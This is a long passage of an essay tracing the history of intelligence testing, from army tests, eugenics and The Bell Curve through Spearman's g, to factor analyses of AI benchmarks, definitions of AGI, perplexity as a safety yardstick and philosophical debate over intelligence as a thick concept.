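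Brigham found that immigrants' scores rose with the length of time they had lived in the United States, and that men who had arrived before 1902 did as well as White men born there. The natural explanation is that people who stay longer learn more English and more about American products such as Crisco, but Brigham concluded that each new group of immigrants was less intelligent than the one before. The anthropologist Franz Boas attacked this reasoning in an article excerpted in JTA's *Digest of Public Opinion on Jewish Matters*. In 1924 the Black educator Horace Mann Bond urged Black students to learn every detail of the tests, because people were using them for propaganda. Facing History's *Challenging Racist Assumptions* reprints his warning.

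In 1930 Brigham withdrew his conclusions. He accepted that the army's method of combining scores from different tests was faulty and wrote that his study "with its entire hypothetical superstructure of racial differences collapses completely". Cave takes this as an admission that Brigham's whole analysis of inherited racial difference was baseless. Owen gives him less credit, noting that Brigham spent only two sentences on his own study, said nothing about Black Americans, and blamed "existing tests".

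By then Brigham had created the SAT, the American college entrance test. Cave says Brigham meant it to keep elite universities mostly White. Owen thinks this claim is misleading, because Brigham and the College Board took the exclusion of Black people for granted and saw no need for a test to achieve it.

Historians disagree about how far the tests shaped the Immigration Act of 1924, which cut immigration from southern and eastern Europe by basing national quotas on the census of 1890. Gould wrote that Congress "frequently invoked the army data" and might never have considered such quotas without the data and eugenic propaganda. But Mark Snyderman and Richard Herrnstein went through the record and, according to Econlib, found that testing came up only once in more than 600 pages of floor debate, when a speaker criticized it. None of the leading testers appeared as a witness.

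In *Analysis of America's Modern Melting Pot*, Harry Laughlin, a eugenicist who advised the House immigration committee, told its members that mental tests would screen immigrants better than literacy tests. But the Immigration Act of 1924 did not require any mental tests, and Congress had passed its first national quotas in 1921, two years before Brigham's book.

Snyderman and Herrnstein's argument is the more convincing one. Owen accepts their main finding but does not think it clears the testers, because he believes they had the same prejudices as Congress. The finding only partly supports Cave's history. Brigham certainly used claims about intelligence to argue for exclusion, but the politicians would probably have excluded the same people without him.

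### Sterilization

Mental tests were much more closely tied to sterilization policy. Indiana passed the first American sterilization law in 1907, before Goddard had translated Binet's test. Testing therefore did not create the policy, but it gave officials a way to choose whom to sterilize. American states eventually sterilized more than 60,000 people.

According to Today in CLH's *Three Generations of Idiots is Enough*, Carrie Buck was an eighteen-year-old White woman and an inmate of a Virginia institution whose superintendent said she had the mental age of a nine-year-old. Virginia wanted to sterilize her under a 1924 law, and the Supreme Court allowed it by eight votes to one. Writing for the majority in *Buck v. Bell*, Holmes (1927) reasoned that the state may call on its best citizens to die in war, so it may ask a lesser sacrifice of people who "sap the strength" of the state. He compared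 the operation to compulsory vaccination and concluded that "Three generations of imbeciles are enough," referring to Buck, her mother and her baby, who were all supposedly defective.

In 1985 the historian Paul Lombardo argued that Buck had not been feeble-minded, and Milestone Documents' *Buck v. Bell* calls his argument convincing. Buck's daughter later made the school honour roll. But Holmes's argument would have been no better if the diagnosis had been right, because a low score does not by itself entitle the state to decide whether a woman has children.

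### Testing in the British colonies

British psychologists also tested people in the colonies. In *Ruling Minds* (2016), the historian Erik Linstrum writes that these psychologists often used their findings to question racial stereotypes, and that many officials distrusted them. The authorities had more use for testing as a way to choose among colonial subjects for roles as soldiers, pupils or workers.

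Mental tests are poorly suited to defending rule over a whole people, because scores overlap and some of the ruled will do better than many of their rulers. A claim that nobody can check, such as that Africans are childlike, avoids this risk. Britain had also governed most of these places for decades before anyone tested the inhabitants.

### Why boys and girls score the same

In 1916 Terman found that girls scored slightly higher than boys at most ages. He suggested that so few women had become eminent for reasons unrelated to intelligence, including their exclusion from professions. These published views count against Cave's description of him as deeply sexist.

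When Terman and his colleague Maud Merrill revised the test in 1937, they dropped a few of the trial items that showed the largest sex differences, because they thought such items were probably unfair. Boys and girls have averaged about the same on tests of this kind ever since, partly because test designers aim for that result.

Boys do better on some tasks and girls on others, so total scores depend on the mixture of tasks. Terman and Merrill had to decide in advance that a large difference between boys and girls was a fault in the question. Equal average scores therefore cannot prove that the sexes are equally intelligent. Terman and Merrill made no such decision about race, and their sample of 3,184 people contained only White Americans.

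Test designers can't produce any result they like by choosing items. Terman and Merrill could balance the sexes easily because each sex did better on some kinds of item. Black and White Americans' averages have differed in the same direction on most kinds of item, so dropping a few questions would not have closed the gap. This pattern does not show what causes the gap. The designers also needed items that older children passed more often than younger ones, and a test containing only items that suited one group would probably have predicted school results badly.

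### Tests as a way to find talent

Tests also helped people whom the existing system had passed over. In 1921 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson devised one for Northumberland, in northern England, where many rural schools never put anyone forward for a secondary school scholarship. He wanted to find clever children whom nobody had taught to pass the usual examinations. In 1935 Paul Witty and Martin Jenkins, who was Black, described a nine-year-old Black girl in Chicago with an IQ of 200, a score that was hard to explain for anyone who believed both in the tests and in the ranking of races.

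The best modern evidence comes from a study by the economists David Card and Laura Giuliano of a large school district in Florida. The district relied on parents and teachers to suggest children for gifted classes until 2005, when it began giving all its seven- and eight-year-olds a short non-verbal test. The number of poor children in those classes then nearly tripled, and the number of Black children rose by about 80%. The district had a lower IQ threshold for poor children both before and after the change, so the numbers rose because the test found qualified children whom teachers and parents had overlooked.

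This counts against telling the history of testing only as a history of domination, though it doesn't refute Cave, who does not claim that tests are useless. Inherited wealth and family connections can be harder to compete with than a test, and reformers on the left supported testing for that reason. But identifying the cleverest poor children does not settle what the rest deserve.

### The Bell Curve and the causes of group differences

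Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray revived the argument over IQ, class and race in *The Bell Curve* (1994). They argued that American society increasingly sorted people by intelligence, and that low IQ explained unemployment, crime and dropping out of school better than a poor background did. They also discussed the average IQ gap of about 15 points between Black and White Americans. They thought it highly likely that both genes and environment contributed to the gap, but declined to say how much each did.

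Gould (1994), in *Curveball*, attributed to them the stronger claim that the gap was mostly genetic. His main objection holds against either version. Suppose that in a poor Indian village tall fathers have tall sons and short fathers short ones, so that height is highly heritable. The men may average five feet six, and better food could still raise their grandsons to five feet ten. Differences *within* a group can therefore be largely genetic while the difference *between* two groups is entirely environmental. He added that average scores in some countries had risen by 15 points since the Second World War, which is too fast for genes to explain. (He also denied that the general factor, g, is a real thing in the head.)

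*Mainstream Science on Intelligence*, a statement drafted by Gottfredson (1994) and published in the *Wall Street Journal* that December, replied to critics of *The Bell Curve*. Its signatories agreed that IQ predicts success in school and work, and that the tests predict equally well for all Americans who grew up speaking English. Gould accepted that the tests predict equally well, but noted that this leaves open whether unfair treatment lowers Black Americans' scores. The statement gave "no definitive answer" on why average scores differ between groups, but reported that most experts thought environment was important and that genes could also play a part.

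Gottfredson invited 131 researchers to sign the statement. A hundred replied in time, and 52 signed. Of the 48 who declined, only seven said it did not represent the mainstream, and eleven did not know whether it did. The statement therefore had real support, but Gottfredson chose whom to invite, so the responses cannot be taken as the view of the profession as a whole.

A task force of the American Psychological Association reported in 1996 that nobody knew what caused the gap in average IQ scores between Black and White Americans, and that there was certainly no support for a genetic explanation. Gottfredson says the report only reinforced her statement, but it was clearly more sceptical on this point. The American Society of Human Genetics said in 2018 that genetics does not support ideas of racial supremacy. In 2023 the US National Academies advised researchers to stop using race as a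 stand-in for genetic variation.

Some people hoped that DNA would settle the question. Geneticists can now add up the effects of many thousands of genetic variants into a score that weakly predicts how long someone will stay in education. In a study of 1.1 million people published in 2018, this kind of score accounted for about 11% of the variation in schooling among people of European descent, but under 2% among African Americans. The researchers had built the score from Europeans' DNA, and the variants they used as markers do not track the same causes equally well in other populations. A difference between two groups' average scores may therefore reflect how the score was built.

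In 2021, Kevin Bird tried to allow for such problems and found no support for a genetic explanation of the gap. The geneticist David Reich has warned colleagues against insisting that populations cannot differ on average in traits such as cognition. He is equally critical of people who claim to know what those differences are, because he thinks they have no evidence.

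## General intelligence: one factor in people and in machines?

An IQ test combines scores on very different tasks into one number. The best reply to the objection that these tasks are too different to add together is that people who do well on one tend to do well on others. This reply goes back to the English psychologist Charles Spearman, who in 1904 published a table of boys' results at a preparatory school. Boys who did well in Classics tended to do well in French too, with a correlation of 0.83. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no tendency to do so.) Classics marks even had a correlation of 0.66 with the ability to tell musical notes apart.

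Psychologists have since found positive correlations among nearly all the mental tests they have tried, a pattern they call the positive manifold. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, a comparison of human and machine testing, Krakauer (2026) describes the pattern as robust across tests, populations and cultures. One might instead have expected talents to trade off, since time spent on French leaves less time for mathematics.

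### From correlations to g

Spearman proposed that every test score depends on a general factor, g, which affects all the tests, and on something specific to that test. If he was right, two tests correlate only because both depend on g, and their correlation should equal the product of their correlations with g. Tests that correlate with g at 0.9 and 0.6, for example, should correlate with each other at 0.54. This is a stronger prediction than positive correlations alone, and Spearman's table fitted it fairly well.

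Suppose a large group of people takes four tests, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. In Spearman's theory, each test then correlates with g at about 0.71, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5.

Researchers today often use a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between people.

1. Rescale each test so that its variance, a measure of how widely the scores spread, is 1. The four tests together have a variance of 4.
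2. The tests are all alike, so they get equal weights. The method requires the squares of the weights to add up to 1, which makes each weight ½.
3. The plain sum of the four scores has a variance of 4 from the tests themselves, plus 2 × 0.5 for each of the six pairs, which makes 10.
4. Halving every score divides the variance by four, giving 2.5. This number is the eigenvalue of the first component.
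5. The first component therefore accounts for 2.5 ÷ 4, or 62.5%, of the total variance.

Even four entirely unrelated tests would give 25%. The figure also depends on the number of tests, since ten tests that all correlated at 0.5 would give 55%. The figure is larger than the 50% Spearman would credit to g, because the component also picks up some of what is specific to each test. Percentages from studies with different tests and methods are therefore only roughly comparable. According to Krakauer, a first component usually accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in people.

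### Thomson's dice

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson, who later designed the Northumberland test, showed that throwing dice could produce Spearman's pattern. He proposed that a mind has many small, independent elements, and that each test draws on some of them.

Suppose there are 100 elements, and a person's strength in one is unrelated to their strength in any other. Each test uses 50 elements picked at random, and a person's score is the sum of their strengths in those 50. Any two tests will share about 25 of their 50 elements, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. The overlap varies by chance, but about two-thirds of pairs will share between 23 and 27 elements, which gives correlations from 0.46 to 0.54.

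This table of correlations is almost the same as the one in the earlier example, and its first component is about the same size. But nothing in Thomson's model influences every test, since each element matters to only about half of them. Every test correlates at 0.71 with each person's total across all 100 elements, just as it did with g, and in this model g is that total.

Two people with the same total may have quite different strengths, and someone with a low total can have elements that a high scorer lacks.

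### A summary or a thing in the head?

In *The Mismeasure of Man*, Gould accepted that the correlations were real but objected to Spearman treating a statistical summary of them as a thing inside the head, something like mental energy. Gould called this mistake reification. He thought it had allowed testers to present g as a single inherited quantity and to rank people by it.

Gould argued that a strong first component may not have a single cause. He imagined recording his own age, the population of Mexico, the price of Swiss cheese, the weight of his pet turtle and the distance between galaxies over ten years. All five go up, so they all correlate. He also drew on the American psychologist Louis Thurstone, who had described the same kind of test data in terms of several separate abilities, such as verbal and spatial ability, without any g. Neither description is mathematically better than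 the other. However, Thurstone's abilities correlated with one another, so g could be extracted from those correlations.

Defenders of g usually reply that it has predictive power, which Gould's turtle lacks. Krakauer notes that g strongly predicts job performance, educational attainment and health. Defenders can also point out that the g factors from different test batteries, compiled by different people, correlate at more than 0.95. If g were an accident of test selection, it should vary much more from one battery to the next.

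These replies show that g is a stable and useful summary, not an arbitrary one. They are weaker evidence for a single cause, because both findings would also hold in Thomson's model. A person with more elements would tend to do better at school and at work. Two batteries of twenty tests, with each test sampling at random from the 100 elements, would give totals that correlate at about 0.95.

Krakauer distinguishes "psychometric g", the statistical regularity, from "psychological g", a single capacity that explains it. Some psychologists accept the regularity but explain it differently. According to one theory, mutualism, abilities help one another grow during childhood, so that a child who reads well learns to reason better, and vice versa. The evidence does not settle which explanation is right, and Gould was entitled to object to anyone who wrote as though it did.

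His objection weakens the case for ranking people less than he may have hoped. Economists rank countries by national income without supposing that income is a substance, and a school could rank its pupils by a total of Thomson's elements. But if g is only a summary, a ranking by g no longer looks like a fact of nature, because people chose the tests that g summarizes.

### Factor studies of AI models

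AI developers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, to compare models. A table of models and their benchmark scores looks much like Spearman's table of boys and their marks, and several researchers have analysed such tables the same way.

In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance in 591 language models' scores on 12 benchmarks. According to Krakauer, they preferred to call what they had measured achievement rather than intelligence, because they found little sign that the models could solve unfamiliar problems. A year earlier, Ryan Burnell and colleagues had needed three factors to account for the variation in scores among only 29 models.

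Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark was strongly related to it. They concluded that many benchmarks measure much the same thing, and they regard this overlap as a limitation of current testing.

Krakauer found an even larger factor in a smaller sample of 19 models, all of which had scores on his five main benchmarks. These benchmarks cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance in scores.

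The problem Gould illustrated with his turtle is serious here. Developers try to make each model better than the last, so later models score higher on everything, and any two benchmarks will correlate for that reason alone. Krakauer tested this by estimating how fast scores on each benchmark rose over time and subtracting that trend. The factor's share fell from 90% to 77%, and all the correlations stayed positive. Steady improvement therefore explains part of the factor, but probably not most of it.

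Model size may explain much of the rest. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for how many parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) a model has. Bigger models do better at nearly everything. When Kearns built size into the analysis, the dominant factor disappeared, and the new analysis better predicted scores on benchmarks it had not used.

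This could support Spearman, since size is a single cause that affects every test. It could also support Thomson, since size is not itself an ability, and a bigger model might do better because it has absorbed more separate facts and procedures. Models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text, as Krakauer points out, so their scores could be correlated because of this shared training. Nobody can count the elements in people or check what every person has read, but researchers could in principle train models of different sizes on different texts and see how the factor changes.

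### Is the factor getting weaker?

Krakauer also divided the models by release date and analysed four benchmarks within each period, leaving out graduate-level science.

| Released | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

He attributes the decline to specialization. In 2023 every company was improving its models in much the same way, by making them larger and training them on more data. From late 2024 some models also worked through long chains of reasoning before answering, and their lead over other models was greater in hard mathematics and science than in general knowledge.

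The figure of 64% rests on only four models. Krakauer acknowledges that this is too few for a statistical test and that a second factor remains only a suggestion. The benchmarks were also becoming too easy. Once most models score above 90% on a test, the small remaining differences are partly luck, and luck on one test does not correlate with luck on another. The falling share could therefore come from easier tests as well as from more varied models.

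Krakauer also argues that once the general factor is removed, abilities trade off against each other. His evidence is that the leftover correlations average −0.24 across the five benchmarks. But removing a first component makes these correlations negative by arithmetic alone. If five tests all correlate equally, the leftover correlations are exactly −0.25 whether or not the abilities trade off. His more detailed finding, that hard mathematics still correlates with science and school arithmetic with coding, is better evidence of some structure beneath the general factor.

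### An AGI score from human abilities

Spearman's successors eventually compromised with Thurstone. In the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, g is at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory are below it, and many narrow abilities are at the bottom. *A Definition of AGI*, published by Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors in October 2025, is based on this model. It scores two OpenAI models on ten broad abilities, each weighted at 10%.

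| Domain | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | History, science, current affairs | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unstated rule | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Updating a short list of digits | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling a story later | 0% | 0% |
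| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas fast, not inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Spotting what is missing from a picture | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Keeping a musical beat | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Reaction time | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Both models are now out of date, and their scores are mainly useful for showing how the scale works. GPT-5 got 36 of the 40 points in the first four domains but only 21 of the 60 in the rest. People could have called it close to general intelligence or a failure, depending on whether they cared mostly about reading, mathematics and reasoning or mostly about memory.

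Hendrycks and his co-authors chose equal weights to reward breadth, which is a reasonable aim. In human testing, however, the correlations between tests determine how much each one contributes to g, so the equally weighted total is not a measurement of g in machines. Equal weighting also makes the scale unsuitable for people. A deaf mathematician would lose most of the marks for auditory processing, but this would not show that she lacks general intelligence.

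Some of the questions, such as who the president of the United States is and what the Congress of Vienna was for, depend on culture, as the army's question about Crisco did. This is less of a fault than it was in 1917, because the definition openly takes a well-educated adult as its standard, whereas the army's psychologists thought they were measuring something inborn.

A more serious criticism is that a human test may not measure the same thing in a machine. Repeating a long string of digits tests a person because human memory is limited, but a computer can store the string easily. A person's score on one test also helps predict their untested abilities, because psychologists know how abilities correlate in people. They cannot assume that abilities correlate in the same way in machines.

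Haznitrama and colleagues had people and models play a game in which players search boxes for hidden tokens and must avoid boxes they have already ruled out. People did slightly worse on the harder version, but nearly perfectly once they could see a record of their moves. The models had the full record throughout, yet several scored close to zero when the harder version was presented as pictures. People had trouble remembering their moves, while the models failed to use the record they were given. Only eleven people took part, but it seems unlikely that the same score means the same thing for people and models.

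People and models also differed on pattern-completion puzzles, where people did better with pictures than with strings of symbols and models did better with the symbols. Of the ten models, only GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro tended to do worse in the same conditions as people.

Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, describes a related weakness in ordinary benchmarks. Designers of tests for people have to define the ability they want to measure and rule out other explanations of a high score. Benchmark designers more often collect a very large number of questions and hope that these cover the subject. *A Definition of AGI* improves on this practice, since it at least lists the abilities it is meant to test.

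The definition can also be defended without g. A driving test covers parking, signalling and emergency stops, and it would be a sensible test even if these skills were unrelated. The ten domains can be defended in the same way if they are read as a checklist of what a well-educated adult can do. The single percentage is harder to defend, because a total of 57% does not show which tasks a system can do.

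### One yardstick for the whole industry

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a much simpler scale. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as somebody choosing among four equally likely options, so a lower perplexity is better. Developers usually report the logarithm of this number, which they call the loss.

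Pachocki reasons that most of a model's intelligence comes from the first stage of training, when it learns to predict an enormous amount of text, and that later methods mostly draw on what is already there. On OpenAI's main set of test data, he put log-perplexity at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 when a model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

He wanted companies to use the measure for safety. They would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

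Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic in December. He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but he thought it had serious drawbacks as a limit. It does not measure what a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, when the model is rewarded for solving problems and writing code well. Developers can also change the loss by changing the training data or the format of the test. He argued that a cap on loss would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be a more dangerous way to make models more capable.

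His examples support him on reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than the company's reasoning model o3 but scored 137, compared with o3's 149.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the size of this effect in open-weight models. At fixed perplexity, their capabilities still improved about half as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress, which would make it an imperfect limit but still a useful one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, similarly calls perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several.

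Kaplan's evidence against using a single scale comes from Anthropic's index, which is itself a single scale. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index Anthropic built on combines many benchmarks using item response theory, a method from human testing. The method assumes that a model's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the model's ability and the question's difficulty. It places both on the same line, so researchers can compare models that took different tests. But the line has only one dimension, so the index assumes something like the general factor that Krakauer thinks may be weakening. For pacing, Kaplan wants separate measures of overall capability, of how well models can evade monitoring, and of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

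### What machine scales inherit from the ranking of people

AI evaluation has inherited factor analysis, item response theory and the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model from the testing of people, along with the temptation that Gould described. Pachocki's title puts perplexity beside intelligence, and a reader could easily think of a falling loss as a growing amount of one substance. The choice of content matters here too, because each company measures loss on its own code. OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures are therefore not directly comparable, and a model could become much better at poetry without its measured loss changing.

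Perplexity has little to do with IQ, because it measures how well a model predicts a particular body of text, without comparing the model with others. Pachocki also proposes treating a good score as a reason to hold a system back, which is close to the reverse of Goddard's view that a high score was a claim to higher rank.

The scale also has no sensible place for human beings. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people are worse than even fairly small language models at guessing the next piece of text, though those models were far less capable than people at most other things. OpenAI's leaders want to limit how capable AI becomes relative to people. Perplexity cannot be used to measure this, so they would need tasks that both people and machines can attempt, and they would have to decide which human abilities to count.

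## Intelligence as description and praise at once

To decide which human abilities to count, people have to decide which ones matter. Some philosophers think the word "intelligence" already contains a judgment of this kind, because intelligence is a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Bernard Williams introduced the label in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, someone who calls an act selfish normally means that it is bad, but the act is selfish only if the person also put her own interests ahead of other people's to some extent. "Bad" and "wrong" express thin concepts, which evaluate an act but give almost no idea of what it was like.

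### Can the description do without the praise?

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone could keep the descriptive part of a thick concept and drop the evaluative part. R. M. Hare thought this was possible because he took a word like "selfish" to join a neutral description to a separate criticism. A free-market enthusiast could then agree that a trader had put himself first and see nothing wrong with it.

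John McDowell argued against this with the example of an outsider who cannot even imagine sharing the values of the people he observes. Suppose they call certain acts lewd. The outsider can memorize which acts they have already called lewd, but McDowell doubted that he could predict which new ones they would, because only someone who understands the sexual morality behind the word can see what the acts have in common. If he is right, no neutral description picks out the same acts as "lewd" does.

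This does not show that description and evaluation are inseparable. Perhaps "selfish" means "bad in a certain way because of this particular instance of putting oneself first". The two parts would then be distinct, but the outsider would still misapply the word because he would not know which instances are bad.

Description and evaluation seem easier to separate in "intelligent" than in "lewd", because an outsider who doesn't admire cleverness could still learn to predict who will do well on a vocabulary test. She might find it harder to work out why people call a chess player intelligent and a goalkeeper merely talented.

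### Anderson's argument

In *Situated knowledge and the interplay of value judgments and evidence* (2002), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued that science is not neutral among social and political values and should not try to be, with intelligence research as one of her cases. *Thick Concepts and Impartiality* (Risjord, Khalifa and Millson, 2025) quotes her three-condition definition of a thick concept.

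1. Facts guide people in applying it. Nobody can sensibly call a man intelligent if he fails at every mental task he tries.
2. It supports conclusions about what to do. If one applicant is more intelligent, that seems to be a reason to give her the place.
3. People's interests and values settle what falls under it. The things it covers belong together because they matter to people in a similar way.

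The third condition is the controversial one. One can reasonably ask what the vocabulary questions and visual puzzles in an IQ test have in common that throwing a ball accurately lacks. As Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li present Anderson's argument, experts disagree about which abilities count as intelligence because the answer depends partly on which abilities people have reason to care about.

In 2019, Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham proposed avoiding this problem by studying g, whose boundaries they regard as a matter of statistical observation. They reported finding g in 31 non-Western countries. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that g helps only at the most general level. Psychologists still disagree about how many broad abilities there are below g and what to call them.

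A defender of g could answer that this disagreement is statistical too, and that a test belongs in the battery if it correlates strongly enough with the others. This answer is reasonable, and it removes some of the value judgments from the choice of tests. But it doesn't explain why anybody should care about g, and the usual explanation is that g predicts things people already care about, such as success at work.

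Anderson also thought, following Gould, that the dispute between Spearman's supporters and critics such as Thurstone was partly about whether society has a single hierarchy of abilities. Even if she is right about their motives, those motives do not show whose theory was better. She wanted researchers to investigate what would allow members of every group to develop their abilities fully, but to accept whatever answer the evidence supported.

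### Tasks, validity and lock-in

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li extend the argument to AI benchmarks. They find that values enter both IQ tests and AI benchmarks through the choice of tasks, the standard of validity, and lock-in.

The value judgements in a benchmark are easiest to see in its choice of tasks. SuperGLUE, released in 2019, averages the results of eight language tasks into one score, which its designers offered as a measure of progress towards general-purpose understanding of English. HELM, a later benchmark, also tests whether a model can recognize abusive language, so a model that reads well but cannot tell an insult from a joke would lose marks on HELM but not on SuperGLUE. HELM's designers openly chose tasks for their social importance, while critics of SuperGLUE suspect that its tasks were chosen largely because the data were available. Even if convenience was the reason, the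 choice affects what developers work on, because they want their models to rank first.

Validity concerns whether a test measures what its users think it measures. Arthur Jensen, a prominent defender of IQ tests, considered them valid if they improve predictions of how people will perform in some larger and more important sphere. Psychologists usually cite how well the tests predict school results, careers, health and length of life. If they instead asked how well the tests predict who will look after a sick parent, the tests might look much less valid.

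AI developers face a similar choice when they decide whether a model is good enough. They often test it on held-back examples from the same data set as its training examples, which shows only that it has learned that data set. A detector of abusive language might agree with annotators in one country and misjudge ordinary speech in another. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li think developers should demand more evidence that a model works when its mistakes would do more harm. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk.

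Lock-in, which Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li call path dependence, happens when an early choice makes its alternatives harder to adopt later. If a school gives better teaching to children with high IQ scores, those children will probably do better afterwards, and the test will seem to have predicted their success even though it helped cause it.

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li's example from AI is GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor. Seven of its tasks, nearly the whole set, involved matching one sequence of text with another. Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, are very good with sequences, and Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li ask how much GLUE's choice of tasks helped them become dominant. It cannot be the whole explanation, because transformers appeared a year before GLUE and have since succeeded at many things GLUE never tested. But their success doesn't show what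 other methods would have achieved with the same money and attention, which nobody has tested.

### What definitions of AGI leave out

*Unsocial Intelligence* classifies definitions of AGI and human-level AI by the choices they involve. The table gives the main ones apart from economic value.

| Choice | One option | Another option |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Only mental tasks count | The machine must also act in the world, for example by making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen |
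| Results or process | Only what the machine can do matters | It must also work somewhat as a human mind does |
| Breadth | It must be good at many things | It may match people without being general |
| Comparison | One machine against one person | Machines against groups, up to all of humanity |
| Goals | It pursues whatever goals it has | It can also judge which goals are worth pursuing |
| Measurability | The definition must come with a practical test | It may include things that nobody can yet measure |
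| Favoured tasks | Mainly language | Mainly logic and mathematics |

OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of "economically valuable work". An hour spent caring for a sick man counts as such work if a hospital pays a nurse for it but, on a narrow reading, not if his daughter does it unpaid. *Unsocial Intelligence* treats this as an assumption that other kinds of work are less valuable. That inference is a little hasty, because an economist forecasting unemployment has good reason to look at paid work without thinking it more valuable than the daughter's. The assumption is more questionable when a company makes the definition part of its mission for all of humanity, as OpenAI did.

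*Levels of AGI*, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, grades systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do. A "Competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, and the language models of 2023 reached only the level below, "Emerging". The researchers wanted tasks that people value for more than economic reasons, but left out physical tasks without explaining why. They also wanted one scale for comparing models, measuring progress and assessing risk. *Unsocial Intelligence* questions whether one scale can do all this. A system that could only design viruses would score badly for range, though it might be the most dangerous system on the scale.

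If two programs play chess equally well, one after a hundred games and the other after ten million, François Chollet would call the first more intelligent because it learned more efficiently. Someone who only wants a strong opponent would be equally happy with either. Chollet also restricts the comparison to tasks within human experience, so he still faces the old problem of choosing those tasks.

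Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compares *Levels of AGI*, Chollet's approach and the definition based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model. He concludes that they measure three different quantities, so they can lead to different verdicts on the same system without anyone having made a mistake. He also tests the claim that AI systems were already AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only a definition based on performance supported it. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the verdicts may have changed, but the three definitions still measure different quantities.

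### Legg and Hutter's formula

The most ambitious attempt to avoid choosing tasks came from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. In 2007 they defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To avoid picking environments by hand, they included every one that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- **π** (pi) is the agent, which they describe by how it acts after anything that might have happened so far.
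- **Υ(π)** (upsilon) is that agent's intelligence.
- **μ** (mu) is one environment. It could be a game of chess or a maze, as long as it responds to what the agent does and gives out rewards.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- **Σ** (sigma) means that the products for all these environments are to be added together.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, averaging over chance.
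- **K(μ)** is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that produces the environment. It measures how complicated the environment is.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of program halves it, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones.

The formula doesn't refer to people, schools or jobs. A high score also doesn't imply praise for the agent's goals, because the agent gets full credit for earning reward whatever the reward is for.

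The weights still matter a great deal. Suppose there are only two environments, and agent A scores 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second, while agent B scores 0.4 and 0.8.

| Weights | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 | 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.52 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34 | 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.68 |

A is the more intelligent agent in the first row and B is in the second, though neither agent has changed. The order switches when the first environment's weight falls below about 0.58.

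Legg and Hutter's weights come from the lengths of programs, which depend on the programming language, or more exactly on the reference machine that runs the programs. Chess is a very simple environment in a language with a built-in command for it, but its rules might take pages in another language. Mathematicians often neglect such differences because translating between two languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, but here even one bit can matter. If the weights start at 0.7 and 0.3 and the first environment's program grows by one bit, its weight halves relative to the other's. The weights become about 0.54 and 0.46 after rescaling to add up to 1, and B wins by 0.58 to 0.53.

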